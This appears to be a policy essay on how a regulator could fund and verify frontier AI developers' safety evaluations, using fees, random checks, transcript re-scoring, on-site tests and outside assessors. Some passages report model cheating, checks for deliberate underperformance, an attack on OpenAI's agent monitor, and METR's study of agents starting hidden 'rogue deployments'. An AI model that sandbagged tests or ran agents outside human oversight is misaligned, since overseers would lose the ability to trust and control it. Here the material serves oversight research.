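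Research on how FDA fees affected drug safety is mixed. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found that the fee laws made approvals faster, with no significant change in the share of drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But *The Risk We Bear* (Olson, 2008) found more reports of serious side effects for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the true figure could be far lower or higher, and FDA staff disputed the data. Still, the result is consistent with reviewers settling some doubts too quickly when they are short of time.

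*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) comes closest to separating the effect of more funding from the effect of its source. It found that reviews became faster as the FDA gained staff, whether fees or taxes funded the staff. This suggests that Congress could have achieved much of the same speedup with public money. The deadlines seem to pose a greater risk to safety than the fees, but the two were introduced together, so no study can fully separate their effects.

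An AI law could therefore adopt similar fees without requiring negotiations with developers. Legislators could write the revenue formula into the law with no expiry date and let the authority set its own deadlines after public consultation. Developers could comment like anyone else, but neither the fees nor the deadlines would depend on their agreement.

Developers could also pay a levy into a common fund, from which the legislature would give the authority a fixed budget. The authority's budget for that year would then stay the same if a developer released fewer models or disputed its bill. The NRC works somewhat like this, since its fees recover a budget that Congress has already set. However, legislators can keep the levy and cut the budget. American drug law guards against one version of this problem, in which fees merely replace public money. The FDA can spend its fees only if it also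 spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug review. In fiscal 2025 the minimum was $288 million and the FDA spent $399 million.

An AI fund would also need to limit each developer's share because so few developers would pay into it. Under the FDA's design, Anthropic alone would supply 47% of the money. If the total were $50 million, capping each developer's share at 25% would cut Anthropic's bill from $23 million to $12.5 million, and the other developers or taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

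The US and British institutes already depend on developers' goodwill, and critics should compare fees with that arrangement. A developer couldn't withdraw a compulsory levy as it can voluntary access or free computing. A levy also avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses and pays its own private auditor.

A fee for voluntary testing would be worse than no fee, because it would encourage developers to refuse testing to avoid paying. Any fee large enough to matter needs a law that says who must pay, and preferably one that also requires them to provide the model.

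### Smaller developers

If five developers split $50 million equally, each pays $10 million, which is trivial for OpenAI but 10% of revenue for a developer with sales of $100 million. The FDA deals with this problem partly through waivers. A small business pays nothing for its first application, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. In fiscal 2025, about 43% of applications, counted in full-fee equivalents, carried no fee, mostly because they were for rare diseases. The FDA allows for expected waivers in its revenue target, so the companies that do pay are charged more.

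Generic drug makers pay the FDA yearly fees according to their size. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists fees of $1,927,291 for a large firm, $770,916 for a medium one and $192,729 for a small one, a ratio of 10 to 4 to 1. If an AI authority used the same ratio and treated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as large and two other developers as small, it could raise $50 million by charging each large developer $15.6 million and each small one $1.6 million. To raise $200 million, it would charge them $62.5 million and $6.3 million.

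Developers that pay a discounted fee should not get a lighter test, because a small company can release a model as dangerous as a large company's. The authority should choose which models to test based on their capabilities, and set each fee based on what the developer can pay. Hourly billing would make this difficult, because testing a small developer's model can take as many hours as testing a large developer's.

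### Who has proposed AI fees

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act contains the most developed federal proposal, a cost-recovery fee that would supplement public funding. But the draft gives the US testing centre no clear right to demand models from developers. If only developers who volunteered their models had to pay, the fee would discourage the cooperation the centre depends on.

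Early versions of California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers for handling their safety certifications. The charges could not have exceeded the division's reasonable costs, and the money would have gone into a dedicated fund. Legislators removed the division in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. Like a charge for each model, a charge for each certification would have brought in little money in a year with few releases.

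New York has placed the office that will oversee its RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, inside its Department of Financial Services. That department already bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, so it has experience running a levy.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied the FDA as a model for AI regulation in *Safe before sale* (2023) and suggested that fees on developers could help fund a regulator. The EU already charges large platforms for supervision, but its AI Act contains no similar fee for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission therefore pays for its AI supervision from the EU budget, even for developers it already bills for supervising their search engines or social networks.

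## Rerunning only part of the evidence

Fees could pay for a full testing programme, but they would not increase the time an authority has with a model or the number of specialists available to hire. An authority that can't rerun everything can still check a random sample of developers' results, or replace some reruns with less demanding methods.

### Random checks

The 15 frontier models in the yearly estimate, with seven sets of tests each, would give an authority 105 results to check. Suppose a share f of those results is wrong, and the authority picks k of them at random and always recognises a wrong one. Its chance of finding at least one is:

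**chance of finding an error = 1 − (1 − f)^k**

If a fraction f of the results are wrong, the chance that k checks all land on sound results is (1 − f)^k. When 10% of the results are wrong, 20 checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If a check detects a wrong result only half the time, each check has a 5% chance of finding an error, and the chance for 20 checks falls to 64%. Reaching 95% would take 29 checks in the first case and 59 in the second.

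On the earlier estimate, rerunning all 105 sets of tests would cost $6.5 million a year. Rerunning 20 would cost about $2.8 million and take about 115 person-weeks, or three testers instead of 14. Two thirds of the $2.8 million would go on managers, security staff and secure systems, which the authority needs no matter how few tests it reruns. Three testers couldn't cover every field, so the real saving would be smaller.

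If the authority checks 20 of the 105 results and finds no errors, about a dozen of the 105 could still be wrong by the usual 95% standard, even if every check is perfect. The authority could also flag results that are sound. If it applies the same standard to each of 20 sound results, it has a 64% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. It should therefore ask questions about a mismatch before imposing a penalty.

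More checks don't help with an error that the method can't detect, such as a low score caused by a poor scaffold.

### Choosing what to check

The authority should choose its random checks only after developers have submitted their results. A developer that knew the choice in advance could take care over those results and neglect the others. If developers don't know, 20 checks give them some reason to take care over all 105 results. They would have to keep the checkpoint, scaffold and transcripts for every result until the authority had chosen.

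The strength of that pressure depends on the penalty. Suppose a false result spares a developer the hypothetical 30-day delay that would cost it $82 million. If the authority has a 19% chance of selecting that result and, say, a 50% chance of recognising the error, the developer has a 9.5% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed about $860 million to make cheating unprofitable. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation lasting a year. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum for refusing access to a model, would be $1.5 billion for a company with OpenAI's revenue. This comparison ignores the damage to a developer's reputation, which could be the greater loss.

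Random selection is a poor way to check rare but serious claims. If one of the 105 results is a false assurance that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, 20 random checks will miss it 81% of the time. The authority should check every claim this serious and draw its random sample from the rest. With one cyber claim and one biological claim per model, it would have 30 compulsory checks a year before any random ones.

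All of this depends on developers making claims an outsider can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The objection is strongest for that risk, since a score on a fixed set of cyber tasks is much easier to check. Even for cyber tasks, though, a regulator would still have to tell developers what to report and in what form.

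### Re-scoring the developer's transcripts

Re-scoring saves most of the cost of a rerun because the authority doesn't need the model. In the 20-day schedule for the 71 cyber tasks, reading transcripts takes five days. At $5,000 per person-week, the rate used in the yearly estimate, five people reading for a week would cost $25,000. The whole rerun would cost about $115,000 at the same rate, including tokens.

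In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

Other company records can be just as useful. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR found gaps in the argument without rerunning Anthropic's tests.

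The main weakness of re-scoring is that the developer supplies the records, so it could leave out its most worrying attempts or edit a transcript. An authority could make this harder by requiring developers to number every attempt in advance and file a digital fingerprint of each transcript on the day it is created. A missing number or an altered file would then be obvious. The developer could still run a separate, secret set of tests. Transcripts also can't show what a model would have done with a larger token budget.

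### Supervised tests on the developer's computers

An authority can also run its own tests at the developer's site, with the authority's staff watching. The developer supplies the computing power and can lift its usual rate limits. The version of the model with reduced safeguards can stay on site.

Keeping the model there also gives attackers one fewer place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes neither group got any sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

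Some tests can only be run inside the company. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has gone further and given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR is a nonprofit without legal powers, but a regulator could use a similar arrangement.

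The developer still controls the machines, so it could supply a different checkpoint from the one it plans to release. The authority could check by repeating a few tasks on the public version after launch, though new filters might explain any difference. The developer might also be able to record the authority's private questions and train its next model on them. Replacing a $400,000 question set after every visit would cost more than the computing for independent testing, which is $370,000 per model. An authority should therefore bring only questions it is prepared to lose, or get firm guarantees that the developer won't keep them.

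### Dividing the work between countries

Three institutes would each spend $6.5 million if each reran the tests for all 15 models, or about $3.4 million if each took five models and shared its results. They could also divide the work by field, with one hiring the cyber specialists and another the biologists.

For this to work, the institutes need a common record format. Each file would have to include the result of every attempt, along with the checkpoint, scaffold, settings and scoring rules, so that another institute could recompute the score from the file alone. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes. She also pointed out that the software around a weaker model can let it outperform a stronger one, so the file should include the scaffold.

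Evaluators already share some tools and expertise. METR has released Hawk, its evaluation software, and it works with AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Sharing results is harder because developers may have given each institute confidential files on different terms.

Dividing the work also removes a second opinion. If each institute has a 50% chance of missing a serious flaw in a model, the chance that two testing independently both miss it is 25%. AISI and CAISI both tested Opus 4.6 before release, and some of that duplication was probably worth paying for. Duplication helps less when institutes share software, since a fault in it can cause errors in all their results.

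### Hiring outside assessors

An authority that can't recruit enough specialists can rely on outside ones. The main difficulty is finding assessors who have the necessary skills and don't depend on the developer.

Illinois will require annual audits by private auditors under a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives the revenue threshold as $500 million a year. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. California and New York don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

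Under Illinois's AI safety law, the developer hires the auditor, so the state doesn't have to employ the specialists. But the audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments. An auditor can confirm this without running the model, so a developer that honestly reported a weak test could pass. Illinois could get more from the same audits by requiring auditors to rerun a random sample of results.

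In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, which proposes using federally funded research and development centers. These centers work for government agencies under long-term agreements. Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. She wants the Defense Department to appoint research centers as outside assessors, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

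These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money because their agreements restrict outside work. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense but considers both manageable. Time may be the harder of the two, because the order allows at most 30 days with a model. The centers also depend on the Defense Department for contracts, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government. The proposal is mainly a check on the government's own cyber assessments, so rerunning developers' tests would need a separate instruction.

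The nonprofit METR has more experience inside AI companies than most potential assessors. It says it takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free tokens. By August 2026, it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, seven times CAISI's annual budget.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. More money could solve the staffing problem, and stricter rules could exclude people with personal conflicts. Anthropic's ability to withdraw access is the most serious problem, because only a law can stop a developer from ending the arrangement. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the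 examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have government authority.

Other developers have made narrower arrangements. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

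### Assessing a company instead of each model

METR has also tried assessing whole companies periodically. In February and March 2026, it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used AI agents in their own work. METR prepared a private report for each company, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR.

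METR investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and reports of past incidents. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active company investigation. It said its broad access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

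A second exercise, from August to October, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. At the $5,000 per person-week assumed earlier, their time cost about $140,000. Independent testing of a single model would take more than four times as much.

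METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company thought it plausible that the factor did exceed two (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Rerunning a benchmark would not have uncovered this difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

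Anthropic had some control over what METR published in each of three recent projects. The terms of these projects come from METR (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), respectively.

| METR's project | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
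|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1 (September) | Company records and a few tests | Could review and edit the text; METR approved the final version |
| Review of misalignment risks (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part; made no redactions |
| Assessment of research speed (November) | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

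In the November project, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Under the embedded arrangement announced in October, Anthropic can't veto findings, but it still decides what falls into the categories it may redact. Redactions would matter less to a regulator that could read the full version, though the public would still have to trust the regulator.

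METR considers periodic assessments much more promising for misalignment than tests of a single model at launch. Periodic assessments cover models that a company uses internally before release. But a new model can appear the day after an assessment ends. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release three or four models between assessments six months apart. Each could have new cyber or biological abilities, so periodic assessments can't replace launch tests for those risks.

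### Whether partial checks are enough

Partial checks have already found important problems. METR found an inadequately supported conclusion and an understated estimate mainly by reading Anthropic's evidence. Re-scoring costs a fraction of what a rerun does, and surprise checks give developers a reason to be careful even with results that nobody ends up examining. For a body with CAISSI's budget, checking a few claims thoroughly may be more useful than hurriedly rerunning everything.

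However, checking a developer's results leaves the developer in charge of which tests to run. If a company never tests whether its model can attack power stations, the authority has no result to sample. The model could be dangerous even if every claim the company submits is accurate. A full rerun has the same weakness, so the authority has to choose some tests itself, because spending more on reruns doesn't solve the problem.

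A regulator could check a developer's evaluations without paying for a full independent programme. For example, it could set aside a few weeks of specialists' time for each model to test a danger that the developer had ignored or tested badly. It could also require the developer to run a test that the regulator had designed, then re-score the transcripts itself. The second option is cheaper, but it depends on the developer making a serious effort to bring out the model's ability.

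The best method depends on what the developer claims:

| Developer's claim | Suitable check | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The model scored 20% on this test" | Re-score the transcripts and rerun a random sample of such results | The claim is about a particular test |
| "The model can't carry out a serious cyberattack" | Independent testing for every model | A weak test would support the claim even if it were false |
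| "The model gives novices no dangerous help with biology" | Reanalyse the human study and share the cost of new trials between countries | Each trial is too slow and expensive to repeat for every model |
| "Our safeguards block misuse" | Supervised attacks on the final version | A late change can make earlier results obsolete |
| "AI isn't doubling the speed of our research" | Periodic assessment inside the company | The evidence is in internal records |
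| "We followed our safety framework" | Annual compliance audit | The auditor can check documents and interview staff |
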